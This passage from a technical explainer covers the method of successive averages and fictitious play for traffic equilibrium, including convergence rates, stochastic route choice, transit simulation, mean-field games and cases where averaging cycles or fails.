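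Other variants move traffic away from a bad earlier response instead of waiting for later ones to dilute it. They have to store the earlier responses and their weights, but if the potential is strongly convex, the error falls by at least a constant factor over a fixed number of steps. Each extra decimal place of accuracy therefore takes about the same number of additional steps.

### Moving each group separately

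All the methods so far reroute the same share of traffic for every pair of points. Route-based algorithms store the flow on each route in use, so they can adjust each pair separately. *Bicriteria Traffic Assignment* (Aguirre, Kleywegt and Monteiro, 2026) describes an early version that Dafermos proposed in 1972. It moves traffic from the highest-cost route in use between two points to the lowest-cost route between them.

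Gradient projection, a common modern version, divides the difference in travel time between two routes by the combined slope of the links that only one of them uses, and moves that many travellers to the faster route. At (50, 0) the difference is 40 minutes and the slopes add up to 2, so 20 travellers move, which gives the exact equilibrium.

On the seven-link network, the algorithm handles the two groups in turn, updating travel times in between. The detours carry 750 and 1,813 vehicles after one round, 297 and 1,926 after two, and 269 and 1,933 after three, when the average excess cost is 0.0013 minutes. Simple averaging takes 332 iterations to reach 0.01 minutes, and each iteration requires about as much route searching as one of these rounds. Straight-line costs help here too, because they make each shift exact.

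Route-based methods need a lot of memory, because a city model may have millions of route flows. Bush-based algorithms need less because they store one set of link flows for each origin. At equilibrium, the links used by travellers from one origin contain no loops, so the computer can process them quickly. Boyles and colleagues say bush-based methods are about as fast as route-based ones, but note that their success depends heavily on the programmer's skill.

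The Frank-Wolfe method can also work on one part of the traffic at a time. Ignashin, Yarmoshik and Raigorodskii (2025), in *Stochastic Origin Frank-Wolfe for Traffic Assignment*, pick a random sample of origins at each step and search for shortest routes only from those, leaving the flows from all other origins unchanged. With a tenth of the origins, an iteration takes about a tenth of the time, and in their tests the direction was nearly as good as with all origins. The proven rate is no better than for ordinary Frank-Wolfe. The number of steps needed to bring the expected error in the potential below ε grows like the number of origin-destination pairs divided by ε.

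### Results on real networks

Planners need relative gaps of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000,000. Patil measured how close solutions with such gaps are to equilibrium on twelve test networks with pairs of links that slow each other, such as the two directions of a road. At a gap of 1 in 10,000, total travel time was within 1% of its equilibrium value on the small and medium networks and within 2% on the large ones. At 1 in 100,000, 99% of the links had loads within 1% of their equilibrium values.

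Simple averaging is a poor way to reach a small gap. Mounce and Carey's run on the Sioux Falls network took 108 iterations to reach a gap of one in a thousand. If the gap keeps falling like 1/k, where k is the number of iterations, reaching one in a hundred thousand would take about 11,000. Patil compared the method with Frank-Wolfe and gradient projection on the Sioux Falls, Eastern Massachusetts, Barcelona and Chicago networks, with a target gap of one in a million, and gradient projection outperformed both. With many interacting links, it reached gaps below one in a trillion. Patil compared iteration counts because running times depend on the quality of the code.

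Ignashin and colleagues compared their method, which samples origins, with classical Frank-Wolfe for equal amounts of computation. Their method gave a gap nearly ten times smaller. The benefit was largest on big networks such as Philadelphia and Chicago Regional, and smaller on Sioux Falls and Anaheim. The comparison does not show whether the method also beats route-based or bush-based algorithms, which are usually used to reach small gaps.

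Applied studies sometimes aim for much lower accuracy. *Progressive Lower Bound Evaluation for Urban Road Renovation Scheduling* (2026) runs conjugate Frank-Wolfe with a tolerance of 0.01.

### Rates without a potential

If roads delay each other asymmetrically, there may be no potential function, and the rates above do not apply. Hough proved that the method still converges when costs are monotone, but did not prove how fast. The best evidence on speed comes from fictitious play in two-player zero-sum games, which is the same iteration with costs that are monotone but not strictly monotone.

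The network with three traffic lights is the game of rock-paper-scissors. The total traffic is 1, so the cost of Route 1, which is 2u + 3v + w, equals 2 + v − w. The other two routes cost 2 + w − u and 2 + u − v, so each route beats one rival and loses to the other. The excess cost at the steps where the best response changes approaches 0.82/√k. It was 0.027 at step 976, and reaching a tenth of that takes about 94,000 steps. The best-response flow, the continuous version of the method, would reduce the excess cost like 1/k, since the first k steps cover a time of about ln k and the flow's error shrinks like e^(−t). The method of successive averages is slower because it keeps using each best response until the next step, even after another route has become cheaper.

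Game theorists long hoped that no game would converge more slowly than rock-paper-scissors. Harold Shapiro showed in 1958 that Julia Robinson's convergence proof implies an error of at most order k^(−1/(m+n−2)) after k steps in a game with m and n options. With ten options each, cutting the error tenfold could take 10^18 times as many steps. A year later Samuel Karlin conjectured that the error is always of order 1/√k, which would mean the same reduction takes a hundred times as many steps in a game of any size. In the experiments reported in *Frank-Wolfe Algorithms for Saddle Point Problems* (2016), convergence was always at least that fast.

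Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan had already refuted a strong form of the conjecture in 2014. In their game, each player picks one of n numbers, and one player wins if the numbers match. Fictitious play often produces ties between best responses in this game. If an adversary may break the ties differently each time, the error shrinks only like k^(−1/n). Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono proved in 2021 that fictitious play converges at Karlin's rate in the same game when ties are broken by a fixed rule, so the conjecture could still have been true for programs that use such a rule.

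Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, showed that this slow convergence does not depend on how ties are broken. The paper gives a game with ten options per player in which the error after k rounds is of order k^(−1/3) and no ties occur after the first move. The game contains three linked copies of rock-paper-scissors. Play stays in one copy for a long phase, then moves to the next, where it starts almost from scratch.

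The error is proportional to the highest total payoff that any single option would have earned against the past play, divided by the number of steps. In rock-paper-scissors, the number of steps after q changes of option grows like q² and that payoff grows like q. In Wang's game, the number of steps after q phases grows like q³ and the payoff grows like q². The error therefore shrinks roughly like 1/q in both games, but Wang's game takes far more steps to reach a given q.

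Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, give a repeatable way to turn a game with an error of order k^(−1/p) into a larger one with an error of order k^(−1/(p+1)), again without ties after the first move. Their game with an error of order k^(−1/4) has 20 options per player, and the one with k^(−1/8) has 76. They developed the games with the help of ChatGPT and Gemini and checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean. They leave open which games satisfy Karlin's rate. So far it has been proven for games with payoffs only on the diagonal, like the matching game, and for generalised versions of rock-paper-scissors, under certain rules for ties and starting moves.

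These games can also be turned into road networks by making each option a route and letting the traffic on one route delay another by a large constant minus the payoff in the game. The constant keeps every delay positive and, because the total traffic is fixed, does not affect how routes compare. The resulting costs are monotone, and simple averaging on these roads is as slow as fictitious play in the game. Therefore, no power of 1/k can bound the excess cost for every network with monotone costs. Real junctions are unlikely to look like this, but nobody has proved a general rate for monotone costs on traffic networks. The question is also open for strongly monotone costs, which these games do not have. Hough adds that it is unknown whether step sizes other than 1/k avoid the slowness of fictitious play.

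Choosing the step from the current state may be one way out. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (Markakis and Santorinaios, 2026) picks the step that minimizes the players' total possible gain from switching, which requires no potential. With no lower limit on the step, the method can get stuck. On the network with traffic lights, if everyone starts on Route 1, the best step moves two thirds of the traffic to Route 2 and reduces the excess cost from 1 to 1/3. Routes 2 and 3 then tie for the lowest cost. If the method picks Route 2 again, any further move increases the excess cost, so the best step is zero. Markakis and Santorinaios therefore require a small minimum step, and they prove that the error in a zero-sum game then falls like 1/k, with a constant that depends on the game. Their proof does not extend to road networks.

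## How is the method used when choices are random, destinations are chosen too, or costs come from a simulation?

So far, the fifty travellers have known every journey time exactly and always taken the quicker road. Real drivers misjudge travel times, choose where to go as well as how to get there, and wait in queues that no formula describes. The method of successive averages needs only small changes to handle these cases. It still computes how people would respond to the current flow, then averages that response into the flow with a shrinking weight.

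### Drivers who misjudge travel times

Suppose that each traveller judges the time on each road with a personal error and takes the road that seems quicker. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the share of travellers who choose Route A is

share of A = e^(−θ · c_A) / (e^(−θ · c_A) + e^(−θ · c_B))

Economists call this rule logit choice. θ measures how sensitive people are to cost. With θ = 0.1 per minute, a typical error is about 13 minutes, and 73% of travellers take a road that is ten minutes quicker. As θ increases, the share taking the quicker road approaches 100%.

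A stochastic user equilibrium is a flow that reproduces itself under such a rule. If the travel times are those of the flow x, people's choices add up to x again. In the two-route example, with x travellers on Route A, that road is quicker by 60 − 2x minutes, so the equilibrium solves

x = 50 / (1 + e^(−0.1 · (60 − 2x)))

The solution is about 28.6 travellers on Route A and 21.4 on Route B, with journeys of 38.6 and 41.4 minutes. The times stay unequal because some people on Route B wrongly believe that it is quicker. Total travel time is about 1,990 minutes, ten fewer than at the Wardrop equilibrium, because the errors happen to move the split towards the one that minimises the total. Route A has 29.8 travellers when θ = 1 and 26 when θ = 0.01.

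The simplest way to look for this equilibrium is to replace the flow with the response and repeat. The table compares this with averaging. Both start from the choices people would make on empty roads.

| Step | Route A, repeated substitution | Route A, successive averages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.6 | 36.6 |
| 2 | 10.6 | 23.6 |
| 3 | 49.0 | 28.8 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 28.6 |
| 5 | 49.8 | 28.6 |

Repeated substitution still fails from a better starting point. Near the equilibrium, each extra traveller on Route A lowers the number who would choose it by about 2.4, so every repetition multiplies the error by about −2.4. Moving only a share s of the way multiplies the error by about 1 − 3.4s instead, which is between −1 and 1 for any s below 0.58. With steps of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error after k steps eventually falls roughly like 1/k^3.4. This is much faster than the 1/k in the example without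 perception errors, because the response now changes gradually instead of jumping from one road to the other.

The usual stopping test, whether excess cost is close to zero, doesn't work here because the excess cost at this equilibrium is 62 minutes. A planner can instead compare the current flow with the response to it, meaning the flow that results when travelers choose routes at the current costs. This test works under logit choice, where the difference goes to zero, but not with all-or-nothing responses.

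### What the averaging minimises

For logit choice there is again a potential. Fisk published it in 1980:

F(x) = Φ(x) + (1/θ) · sum, over the routes r, of x_r · ln x_r

Here Φ is the Beckmann potential. In the example, the slope of F is 2x − 60 + 10 · ln(x/(50 − x)), which is zero exactly where the logit formula holds. The Beckmann part pulls the load on Route A towards 30, and the logarithmic part, an entropy term, pulls it towards an even split. Because x · ln x curves upwards everywhere, F also determines the route flows uniquely, which the Beckmann potential does not. In the example with a village between two stages, 16.3 travellers take Route A twice and 9.2 take Route B twice at the only equilibrium.

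Sheffi gives a function that works for other error distributions too:

Z(x) = total travel time − Φ(x) − demand · S(x)

S(x) is the travel time that people expect on the road they pick, including their errors in judging it. The slope of Z with respect to the load on a link is the slope of the link's cost times the load minus the response. A small enough step from the flow towards its response therefore always lowers Z, which is one of the conditions in Powell and Sheffi's convergence proof. Z need not be convex, but Sheffi proves that it has only one minimum if costs rise with load. In Sheffi's example, four travellers choose between routes that take 1 + 2x and 2 + x minutes, with θ = 1. The minimum is at 1.75 and 2.25 travellers, where the routes take 4.50 and 4.25 minutes. The minimisation does not require the flows to add up to four, but they do at the minimum.

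### Responses that contain noise

A well-known flaw of logit choice is that it treats overlapping routes as separate alternatives with separate errors. If Route A ends in two exits a few metres apart and the planner enters them as two routes, the load on Route A rises from 28.6 to 31.0 although no road has been added. Probit choice avoids this by attaching normally distributed errors to links, so routes that share a link also share its error. However, probit has no simple formula for the proportion of travellers on each route, and Sheffi notes that on a network a computer can only estimate it. The computer draws a random time for every link, sends everyone along the routes that are quickest at those times, and averages the results of a few such draws.

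The response is then a noisy measurement, a situation Robbins and Monro studied in 1951. They sought the input at which an unknown function reaches a given value, such as the dose at which half of all patients recover, when every observation contains random error. For traffic, the function is the response minus the flow, and the target value is zero. *System Convergence in Transport Modelling* (Rich, Nielsen and Cantarella, 2010) traces averaging in transport models to this work and cites a 1954 theorem by Blum for the case of many variables.

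As with exact responses, the steps must add up to infinity, but now the effect of the noise must also fade. An error of variance σ² that enters with step s_k adds at most about s_k² · σ² to the variance of the flow. If the squares of the steps have a finite sum, the total variance added by noise after step k shrinks to zero as k grows. This condition on the squares, which exact best responses do not need, ensures that the flow converges with probability one.

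Suppose a computer simulates fifty separate travellers who make logit choices with θ = 0.1. Near the equilibrium, the number who choose Route A typically varies by 3.5 between draws. Under the method of successive averages, the typical error of the flow at step k is about 1.4/√k, or 0.14 of a traveller at step 100. With a fixed step of a tenth the error never falls below about 0.46, and with a fixed step of a hundredth it stays near 0.13. Noise makes the error shrink more slowly than the 1/k^3.4 rate for exact responses, but each step needs only one simulated morning, and the method stores only the current average.

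### Choosing a destination as well as a route

An imaginary link from each destination to a common end point turns the choice of a place into the choice of a route, as in the example of the two beaches. This also works when several roads lead to one of the places. Suppose the fifty travelers can go to the city by Route A or Route B, or to the coast by a road that takes 25 + x minutes. Parking in the city takes each person half a minute for every visitor there, so this is the travel time on the imaginary link from the city. The link from the coast takes no time.

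At equilibrium 30 people go to the city, 20 by Route A and 10 by Route B, and 20 go to the coast. Both city roads take 30 minutes and parking takes 15, so a trip to the city takes as long as the 45-minute road to the coast. The averaging does not change, because the search for the quickest route to the common end point also picks a destination. On empty roads, the quickest route is Route A to the city for everybody.

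Forecasters rarely believe that everyone goes to the cheapest destination, so they usually apply logit choice to destinations. An imaginary link can represent this too. If the number of visitors to place j is proportional to e^(−θ · c_j), where c_j is the cost of getting there, then

c_j + (1/θ) · ln x_j

has the same value for every destination. A link with cost (1/θ) · ln x_j therefore turns logit choice into an ordinary Wardrop equilibrium. Everyone crosses exactly one imaginary link, so a constant added to all of them changes nothing and can keep the costs positive for the route search. With θ = 0.1, 28.6 people go to the city and 21.4 to the coast. The numbers match those of the two-route example because the city is again cheaper by 60 − 2x minutes when x people go there.

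### The loop in travel forecasting

Planning agencies often use separate programs for these choices. A demand model predicts how many people travel between each pair of zones, given the travel times. A route model then assigns those trips to the roads and returns new travel times, which go back into the demand model. Each pass through this outer loop includes a full search for the route equilibrium.

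The outer loop can overshoot just as drivers do. In the two-route example, a demand of D gives a journey of (D + 30)/2 minutes when both roads are in use. Suppose 50 people travel when the journey takes 40 minutes, and each extra minute reduces that number by three. Starting from a demand of 60, the journey takes 45 minutes, so only 35 people travel. The journey then takes 32.5 minutes, so 72.5 people travel, and then 16.25. Averaging instead gives demands of 60, 47.5, 49.6 and 49.8, which approach the equilibrium of 50.

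Rich and colleagues report that many models still repeat the loop without averaging, or do not close it at all, and that they occasionally had convergence problems in several large models. They expect the outer loop to be smoother than the inner one, because the demand model uses travel times averaged over all routes between two zones. But each pass takes a lot of computation, and there may be time for only three to eight in a large model, so guarantees about what happens after many steps are of little use.

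Rich and colleagues compared methods over 14 passes on a test network with nine zones. In light congestion, the loop did well without averaging, often better than with it. Under extreme congestion, it came close to cycling without averaging, and averaging with equal weights was very slow. Weights that grow with the square of the pass number gave the best results. Restarting the average every few passes was nearly as good if the modeller stopped one pass after a restart. Rich and colleagues call this work in progress, and the best weights depend on the network.

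A constant step never settles when responses are all-or-nothing, but it can converge to the exact equilibrium with logit choices, because these change gradually. In the example with θ = 0.1, a constant step of 1/4 makes a small error about seven times smaller at each iteration. In 2006 Bar-Gera and Boyce applied the method of successive averages with constant steps to a non-convex combined travel forecasting model. Without convexity, the earlier proofs do not guarantee convergence, and different starting points might lead to different equilibria, so a modeller has to check both by experiment.

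### When only a simulation knows the cost

Some queues are too complicated to describe with a cost function, so planners simulate them passenger by passenger. Ma (2012), in *A hybrid cross entropy algorithm for solving dynamic transit network design problem*, points out that methods based on derivatives are then unavailable because there is no formula to differentiate. The method of successive averages needs only the costs that the simulated passengers experienced, and it was already widely used for such models.

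Boarding a full train is a good test case. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Priority in Schedule-based User Equilibrium Transit Assignment*, describe the usual approach before proposing a different one. Each passenger chooses a plan, meaning the lines and stops to use, and a time to set out. One step of the averaging then goes as follows:

1. A simulation loads the vehicles in the order of the timetable. Passengers already on board stay there, and those waiting board in order of arrival until the vehicle is full. The rest wait for the next one.
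2. The computer averages the costs of all passengers who chose the same plan and the same time.
3. For each group with the same origin, destination and preferred arrival time, it finds the combination of plan and time with the lowest average cost. This is the best response.
4. The method moves 1/(k + 1) of the passengers to that combination, and the simulation starts again.

For example, two passengers on a slow train, treated as a continuous quantity, can stay on board or change to an express. Staying has a cost of 56 minutes. The express has one free place, so changing has a cost of 46 minutes for the first passenger and 76 for the second, who must wait for the next express and whose cost includes a penalty for being late. If both plan to change, the average cost of changing is 61, so the best response is to stay. The method moves the number who plan to change from 2 to 1, then to 1.33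 and 1.5. At 1.5, one unit of passengers has a cost of 46 and the remaining half unit has a cost of 76. The average is 56, the same as for staying, so the method has reached its equilibrium.

Feng and colleagues object to the equilibrium itself, because the people left on the platform have a travel cost of 76 minutes, 20 more than if they had stayed in their seats, and would probably choose differently the next day. Splitting travellers into smaller groups by departure time reduces such differences on a road, but not on a railway, where the next express still comes 20 minutes later. In their model, passengers compare the costs they actually experience, and can switch only to vehicles that have room for them after everyone with higher priority has boarded.

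They ran both models for students travelling to the University of Hong Kong. The students can take a slow bus with 122 places, or a faster metro that ends in a queue for two lifts holding 24 people each. With 500 students, averaging brought the relative gap below one in a hundred thousand. With 600 or 700, the gap never fell below one in a hundred. Even the accurate solution for 500 was odd in places. Some students who reached the station at 9:02 took the 9:18 lift, leaving places in the 9:17 lift to people who had arrived 15 minutes after them. The two plans had the same average cost, so no one in the model had a reason to switch.

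The result was worse on a transit version of the Sioux Falls network, with ten lines and 2,200 passengers. The smallest gap after an hour of computing was 0.014. This gap is relative to the actual cost instead of the cheapest cost, but the difference is negligible at such values. Even with a gap of 1.4%, 87.5 passengers between one pair of stops followed a plan with an average cost of 73, while 12 followed one averaging 130.

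Feng and colleagues do not explain why the gap stalls, but jumps in cost are a likely reason. A small group at the back of the queue has a cost of 46 minutes while the express has a free place, and 76 minutes as soon as somebody ahead of the group takes it. The proofs for averaging assume continuous costs. Feng and colleagues' own algorithm took 55 minutes on the same network to reduce its measure of error from ten million to below one, but the two algorithms solve different models, so their results are not directly comparable. Feng and colleagues add that their algorithm may fail to find the best solution and does not yet scale to very large networks.

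### Crowds that move through time

In a mean-field game, each member of a very large population continuously chooses how to move over a period of time. At every moment, they incur a cost that depends on their position, their speed and how everyone else is distributed. Examples are people leaving a stadium and traders who buy and sell gradually in a market that their combined orders move. Each person's choice is an entire path, and the distribution of the population at every moment takes the place of the traffic flow. At equilibrium, nobody can lower their total cost by following another path while that distribution stays the same.

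Fictitious play works here as it does on roads. Everyone starts with a guess about how the crowd will move, finds the best path given that guess, and mixes the resulting movement into the guess with a weight such as 1/(k + 1). Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo introduced this version, which averages distributions. For example, if the guess is that everyone walks left and the best response is for everyone to walk right, a weight of one half gives a new guess in which half the crowd walks each way.

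Meynard (2026), in *Learning Controls in Mean Field Games*, averages the people's speeds and directions instead, so in the same situation everyone would stand still. No driver can take the average of two roads, but for walkers or traders such an average makes sense. Meynard proves convergence under these conditions:

- The costs come from a potential, a single function of how the crowd is distributed and how it moves.
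- For any fixed crowd, a person's cost is convex in position and strongly convex in speed, so there is exactly one best path.
- Costs change in a controlled way when the crowd changes.
- The steps shrink, add up to infinity, and have squares with a finite sum.

The distance between the averaged movement and the best response then goes to zero. Any limit of the averages is an equilibrium, at least in a weak, probabilistic sense. This holds even if a random shock, such as a change in the weather, affects everyone at once, provided the starting positions are not too widely scattered. If the potential is also convex, there is only one equilibrium and the movements converge to it. The theorem does not require people to dislike crowds, and it gives no speed of convergence. Meynard tried to remove the condition that costs are convex in position but did not succeed in general.

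The proof resembles the one for roads. One step of size s lowers the potential by at least (a · s − b · s²) · d², where a and b are constants and d is the distance between the average and the best response. The saving, a · s · d², and the correction, b · s² · d², both shrink in proportion to d², so the potential never rises once s is small enough. On roads, the potential sometimes rises because the correction stays large even near the equilibrium.

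Dianetti, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy Regularization in Mean-Field Games of Optimal Stopping*, study games in which each player decides only when to stop, as a firm does when it leaves a market. They add a reward for randomising, which smooths the best response much as the entropy term in Fisk's potential does. Fictitious play then converges if the rewards are monotone, the counterpart of monotone costs on roads. It also converges if they are supermodular, which roughly means that players gain by doing as the others do. As the reward for randomising shrinks to zero, the equilibria approach those of the original game, in general along a subsequence.

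All these results let the weight on new observations shrink, but a person who has to keep adapting might give them a constant weight. *Self-fictitious-play for Potential Monotone Ergodic Mean-field Games* (Bai, Laurière and colleagues, 2026) analyses a player who cares about the long-run average cost and never sees the crowd. The player estimates the crowd's distribution from their own past positions, updating the estimate at a constant rate λ. In games with a potential and monotone costs, on a space that wraps around at its edges, the player's behaviour settles into a stable random pattern whose distance from the equilibrium is at most of order √λ. An example shows that this order can't be improved in general. Similarly, cutting the simulated travellers' fixed step from 0.1 to 0.01 reduced their error from 0.46 to 0.13, slightly more than a factor of √10.

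## When does averaging fail?

The convergence proofs require step sizes that shrink and costs that are monotone or come from a potential. If the potential is not convex, the method still converges to an equilibrium, but there may be several. If the costs have neither property, the method may never converge.

### Costs that fall with use

Some options get better as more people choose them. Suppose people choose between two destinations, each with cost 1 − x when a fraction x of them go there. If everyone goes to the same destination, its cost is 0 and the other's is 1, so nobody moves. This gives two equilibria, one for each destination. The even split, where both costs are 1/2, is a third equilibrium, but a few extra people at either destination lower its cost and attract more.

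The equilibrium the method finds depends on the starting point. With 60% of the people at the first destination, the costs are 0.4 and 0.6, so the best response is to send everyone to the first. At step k, only a fraction 0.4/k of the people are left at the second. If 40% start at the first destination, everyone ends up at the second. From an even split, the outcome depends on the tie-breaking rule.

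The Beckmann potential is 0.75 at the even split and 0.5 at the two one-sided equilibria, so the even split is its maximum. Hadikhanloo and colleagues note that a strict local minimum of the potential (a maximum in their sign convention) is evolutionarily stable, meaning that a small group that deviates does worse than those who stay. Both one-sided equilibria are stable in this sense, but the even split is not.

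The excess cost is small near both kinds of equilibrium, so it can't be used to distinguish them. With 50.1% of the flow at the first destination, the relative gap is only 0.2%, and a planner with a tolerance of 1% would stop there. But the potential is close to its maximum, and a step of one half would take the flow at that destination to about 75%. If the potential is convex, a small excess cost guarantees that the potential is near its minimum.

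Public transport is a practical case, since operators run more trains when more people travel. Suppose the fifty travellers can drive in 30 + x/2 minutes, where x is the number of drivers, or take a train that takes 70 − y minutes with y passengers. If all take the train, the trip takes 20 minutes. If all drive, it takes 55 minutes, and the empty train would take 70. Both are equilibria. The method normally starts from the quickest route on an empty network, which is the road, so it ends at the 55-minute equilibrium with an excess cost of zero.

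Suppose everyone is on the train and the authorities widen the road, which cuts the driving time to 18 + x/2 minutes. The first drivers save two minutes, but the train gets slower as they leave, and in the end all fifty people drive for 43 minutes instead of riding for 20. This is an extreme case of the Downs–Thomson paradox, in which a better road makes everyone's journey longer. Afimeimounga, Solomon and Ziedins, in *The Downs-Thomson paradox*, study how many equilibria such a pair of routes has and which are stable. Iryo and Watling (2019), in *Properties of equilibria in transport problems with complex interactions between users*, warn that uniqueness and stability may also fail when people influence one another's choices or when traffic streams delay each other asymmetrically.

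### Costs that chase one another

In the network with three traffic lights, the best response went round in a circle but the average still approached the equilibrium. A small change to the delays prevents this. Let one unit of traffic divide among three routes with loads x₁, x₂ and x₃ and these costs:

Route 1: x₁ + 3x₂
Route 2: x₂ + 3x₃
Route 3: x₃ + 3x₁

If everyone takes Route 1, it costs 1, Route 2 costs 0 and Route 3 costs 3, so the best response is Route 2. Once most traffic has moved to Route 2, Route 3 has the lowest cost, and once most has moved to Route 3, Route 1 does again. The only equilibrium is the equal split, where every route costs 4/3.

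The method of successive averages cannot reach the equal split, where the lowest cost is 4/3. Each step averages in a best response that puts everyone on one route, and a route that everyone uses costs 1. Each step therefore moves the cost of the chosen route towards 1, and the lowest cost approaches 1 as the run continues.

The table gives the flow at the steps where the best response changes, in a run that starts with everyone on Route 1.

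| Step | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| 94 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 203 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| 424 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 869 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 1,762 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.29 |

The flow approaches a triangle whose corners have 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 of the traffic on the three routes, in rotating order. Between one corner and the next, the traffic on two of the routes halves. With a step size of 1/(k + 1), the halving takes as many steps as the run has already taken, so each side of the triangle takes twice as many steps as the one before, and a full round multiplies the total step count by eight.

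The run therefore looks as if it had converged. A planner who stops when no load changes by more than 0.001 in a step would stop at step 421, with 58% of the traffic on Route 1. With a tolerance of 0.0005, the planner would stop at step 857, with 57% on Route 2. On a graph of load against step number, the lines would look almost flat at both points. The failure is visible in the excess cost, which never falls below about 0.29 in the long run. At step 421 the relative gap is 30%.

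Viossat (2012), in *Game dynamics and Nash equilibria*, gives the general condition, which Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer proved in 1995 for the continuous best-response flow. When everyone is on one route, the next route in the cycle is better by some amount (the gain, here 1) and the remaining route is worse by some amount (the loss, here 2). The condition compares the product of the gains for all three routes with the product of the losses. If the product of the losses is larger, as it is here (8 against 1), the flow approaches the triangle from every starting point except the equilibrium. If the products are equal, as at the traffic lights, or the product of the gains is larger, the flow converges to the equilibrium.

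Viossat also constructs a game with six options in which circling leads even further from equilibrium. Its only equilibrium uses the first three options equally. The first three options and the last three each have their own best-response cycle, but the first cycle passes through a mixture at which the fourth option is the best response. After that, the best response cycles through the last three forever. From almost every starting point, the share of the population using the equilibrium options shrinks to zero. Small changes to the payoffs do not alter this.

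Lloyd Shapley found the first such cycle in 1964, in a game for two players with three options each. Until then, game theorists had widely believed that learning from past play would justify Nash equilibrium. *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample* (2022) repeats the calculation from Shapley's starting point, with both players on their first option, and finds runs of exponentially growing length and no convergence.

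Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, show how to tell which cycles attract nearby play in games with any finite number of players. They draw a graph in which each point is a combination of choices, with an arrow wherever one player would prefer to switch. A cycle with no arrows leading out of it is stable, whatever the exact payoffs. For other cycles, they give a test that a computer can run quickly. The test applies to the best-response flow and to a smoother learning rule from evolutionary biology, and a cycle is stable under one exactly when it is stable under the other. They add that the factor 1/t, the continuous counterpart of shrinking steps, slows the motion without changing where it ends up.

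### Companies that divide their traffic

A company that splits its traffic among routes considers the delay that each added vehicle causes its other vehicles. That delay depends on the slope of the link's cost curve, which other companies' traffic can change. The costs that companies respond to may therefore not be monotone, even if every link's cost rises with its own load.

Harks finds exactly how sharply a cost function f may curve before this causes trouble. With n companies, the condition is

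x · f″(x) ≤ (2(n + 1)/(n − 1)) · f′(x) at every load x

where f′ is the slope and f″ the rate at which the slope itself rises. The factor on the right is 6 for two companies and 4 for three, and it falls towards 2 as n grows. A cost proportional to x^d satisfies the condition if d − 1 is no larger than the factor. Two companies can therefore have powers up to seven, three companies up to five, and any number of companies up to three. The fourth-power curve of the US Bureau of Public Roads is safe with five companies but not with six.

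Suppose a family of cost functions includes every version of each function that is stretched by a positive factor or shifted by a constant. If every function f in the family satisfies the condition and f(x) + x · f′(x) is strictly increasing, every game with n companies and costs from the family has a unique equilibrium. If any function violates the condition, some game with costs from the family has more than one equilibrium, though a particular network may still have only one.

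The same curvature condition determines whether a learning process called the regularised best-response flow is stable in every such game. In this flow, each company continuously moves towards the division of its traffic that minimises the sum of its cost, at current marginal costs, and a small penalty on the squares of its link loads. The penalty makes the response change gradually instead of jumping, and it moves the resting point slightly away from the Nash equilibrium. Without the penalty, the condition still guarantees that the flow approaches the set of equilibria from any starting point, and Hough's theorem extends this to averaging with shrinking steps.

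Harks gives an example with three companies and three links, where the cost of each link at load t is about 0.822 + t⁶/6. Each company has 0.98 units on its own link and 0.01 on each of the other two, so every link has a load of 1. A company can move traffic off its own link only by adding the same amount to each of the other two, as on a detour that uses both. It can shift at most 0.005 units either way.

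If all three companies divert an extra amount θ, each link loses θ and gains 2θ, so its load rises to 1 + θ. The delay curve is so steep that its slope rises by about 5θ. Each company has nearly all its traffic on its own link, so it now benefits more from relieving congestion there. The detour's marginal cost relative to the direct link's therefore falls by 0.8θ, while the penalty raises it by only 0.09θ. All three companies then divert still more, and the deviation grows like e^(7.9t) until the limits stop it.

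This failure cannot occur with three companies when the costs are polynomials of degree five or less with no negative coefficients. It also cannot occur near an equilibrium on parallel routes where every company uses every route, however curved the cost functions are.

### Steps that do not shrink

None of the failures above can occur when a continuum of travellers uses roads with separable costs that never fall with load, because the Beckmann potential is then convex. Averaging can then fail only if the steps do not shrink. A small fixed step leaves the flow near the equilibrium, as Mounce and Carey's theorem implies for gradual shifts, but a large one can leave it much farther away.

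The multiplicative weights learning rule multiplies each route's share of travellers by e^(−ε · travel time) after each day, where ε is the step size, then rescales the shares to add up to 1. This amounts to logit choice based on the sum of all past travel times. In the two-route example, the equilibrium is stable if ε is below 1/12 per minute. With ε = 0.1, the load on Route A ends up alternating between 15.4 and 44.6 travellers. The average load is 30, as at equilibrium, but the average journey takes 48.5 minutes instead of 40 because most people are on the crowded road every day.

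*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) analyses this rule on two identical routes, each with cost x^p at load x. The effective step a is roughly ε times the cost of a route carrying everybody. Near the even split, each day multiplies the error by 1 − a · p/2^p, so the equilibrium is stable against small disturbances if a is below 2^(p+1)/p. Above this threshold, the flow from almost every starting point ends up alternating between a share σ on the first route one day and 1 − σ the next.

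As a grows, σ approaches zero and nearly everyone uses the same road on any given day. The total cost then approaches 2^p times the optimum. The even split is optimal on these roads, so the alternation causes the whole loss. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the largest possible loss at equilibrium on any network with polynomial costs of degree p and no negative coefficients.

| Power p | Threshold for a | Cost relative to the optimum, large a | Worst equilibrium on any network |
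|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 5.33 | 8 | 1.90 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 2.15 |

For high powers the damage comes on suddenly. With p = 4 and a = 10, the two shares are 0.8% and 99.2%, and the average travel time is already about 15 times the optimum. Staying below the threshold doesn't always ensure convergence either. With p = 4 and a = 6.7, a flow near the even split returns to it, but a flow near a 10%/90% split settles into a cycle in which the two shares swap every day.

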